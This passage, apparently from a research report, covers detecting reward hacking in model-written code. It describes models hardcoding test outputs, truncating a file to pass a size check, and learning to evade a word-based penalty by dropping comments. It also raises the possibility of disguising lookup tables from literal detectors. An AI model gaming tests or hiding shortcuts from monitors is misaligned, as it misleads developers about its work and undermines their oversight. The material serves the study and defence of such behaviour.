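A simplicity signal used as an audit flag only selects programs for closer inspection. A false alarm takes some of the auditor's time, but nobody rejects a program that isn't hardcoded because of its score alone.

How much time this takes depends on how common hardcoding is. Jiang and colleagues also ran their model with a neutral prompt that asked it to pass the tests but did not mention hardcoding. Only 37 of 4,000 attempts, about 1%, were shortcuts. At that rate, if the literal detector catches 89% of shortcuts and flags 17% of honest programs, only 5% of the flagged programs are shortcuts.

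A stricter threshold makes the flags more useful. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest programs, the detector with 22 features still caught 88% of the passing shortcuts in the setting with fixed tests. At those rates, nearly half of the flagged programs would be shortcuts even if only 1% of all programs were. Qwen3-8B itself caught 99% at the same rate of false alarms when the researchers showed it each solution and asked whether the solution took a shortcut. That check took about 36 milliseconds per program, compared with about 1 for the features, so an auditor could run the feature detector on every program and use Qwen3-8B only on the flagged ones.

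The next step is to find an input on which the program fails. For the invented task, an auditor who notices the constants 36 and 100 might guess that the general part mishandles square numbers, and then try 49. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. One language model agent looks for signs such as hardcoded outputs, special cases for tested inputs and stubs, then writes a test for the suspected fault. The submission must fail this test, and a reference solution known to be correct must pass it. A second agent checks that the task description requires the behavior being tested.

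TestJack found such a test for 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 submissions that had passed five coding benchmarks. These include ordinary oversights as well as reward hacks. In one case, a test required a compressed file to be smaller than another, so the agent's code cut off the end of the file, which made it invalid. The code contained no expected output for a literal detector to flag, but a test that tried to open the file would fail.

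A cheaper version of TestJack audits random submissions and runs each confirmed test on all the other submissions for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72% of the faulty submissions at 15% of the cost. Starting with the submissions that have the highest literal scores might find the hardcoded ones sooner, but it would delay auditing programs that hardcode nothing, so some random selection would still be necessary.

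The method also needs a reference solution. Without one, an auditor can still use the flag to decide which programs a person should read.

### Using a signal as a training penalty

A developer could instead subtract the signal from the reward during training. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the reward

*R* − *λψ*,

where *R* is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, *ψ* is a detector's score between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt again allowed hardcoding, and without a penalty more than 80% of the passing programs were shortcuts.

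A weak penalty can leave hardcoding as the best option. With *λ* at 0.5, a shortcut with a score of 0.88 still earns 0.56, while an honest program that fails the tests earns at most 0. A strong penalty fixes this but penalizes false alarms heavily. With *λ* at 10, an honest passing program with a score of 0.34 earns −2.4, less than a failing program with a score of zero. The literal detector's average score for honest solutions from the reward-trained copies was 0.34.

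The table shows results for several penalties with *λ* set to 10, on problems not used in training. It gives shortcuts as a share of passing programs and honest passes as a share of all attempts.

| Source of the penalty | Shortcuts, steps 20–120 | Shortcuts, steps 140–240 | Honest passes, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the code | 4.7% | 19.8% | 14.6% |
| Seven literal features | 10.5% | 4.7% | 32.4% |
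| Literal and test-edit features (22) | 2.5% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| The model's internal activations | 1.5% | 0.5% | 24.5% |

The model learned to evade the word-based penalty. Late in training, the word detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below one half, mainly because the model had stopped writing comments that described what it was doing. The programs still contained the stored answers, and the literal detector caught 89% of those 339.

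The penalties based on literals remained more effective than one might expect. The share of shortcuts fell between the two periods, and the penalties seem to have had little adverse effect on honest programs. The difference between the two literal penalties is less informative than it looks because the model could not change the tests in these runs. The 15 extra features were therefore constant, and both penalties depended on the same seven measurements with different weights. The 10.5% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 24.7%.

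These runs are too short to rule out that a model would learn to hide its lookup tables. A penalty on literals rewards a model for writing `7 * 31` instead of `217`, or a polynomial instead of a dictionary, if it happens to try such code during training. The reported shares also include only shortcuts that GPT-5.4 recognized, so any disguised shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate pass.

Spurious rules can also pass despite the penalty. With strong penalties based on activations, roughly 40% of the passes labelled honest still failed at least one hidden test. Some of these programs may have been disguised tables, but others were probably attempts at a general rule that missed a case.

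Another run shows how a penalty can favor programs that do nothing. It used a detector that reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. As training continued, the detector gave honest programs higher scores, until the average penalty on them exceeded the reward for passing. The share of attempts with an empty solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. Retraining the detector on more complete labels prevented this rise. A penalty on size or literals could in principle also favor empty programs, because an empty file has no length and no literals.

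A developer who trains a model against one detector can reserve another for audits. When the model learned to evade the word detector, an activation-based detector that was not used in that training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.
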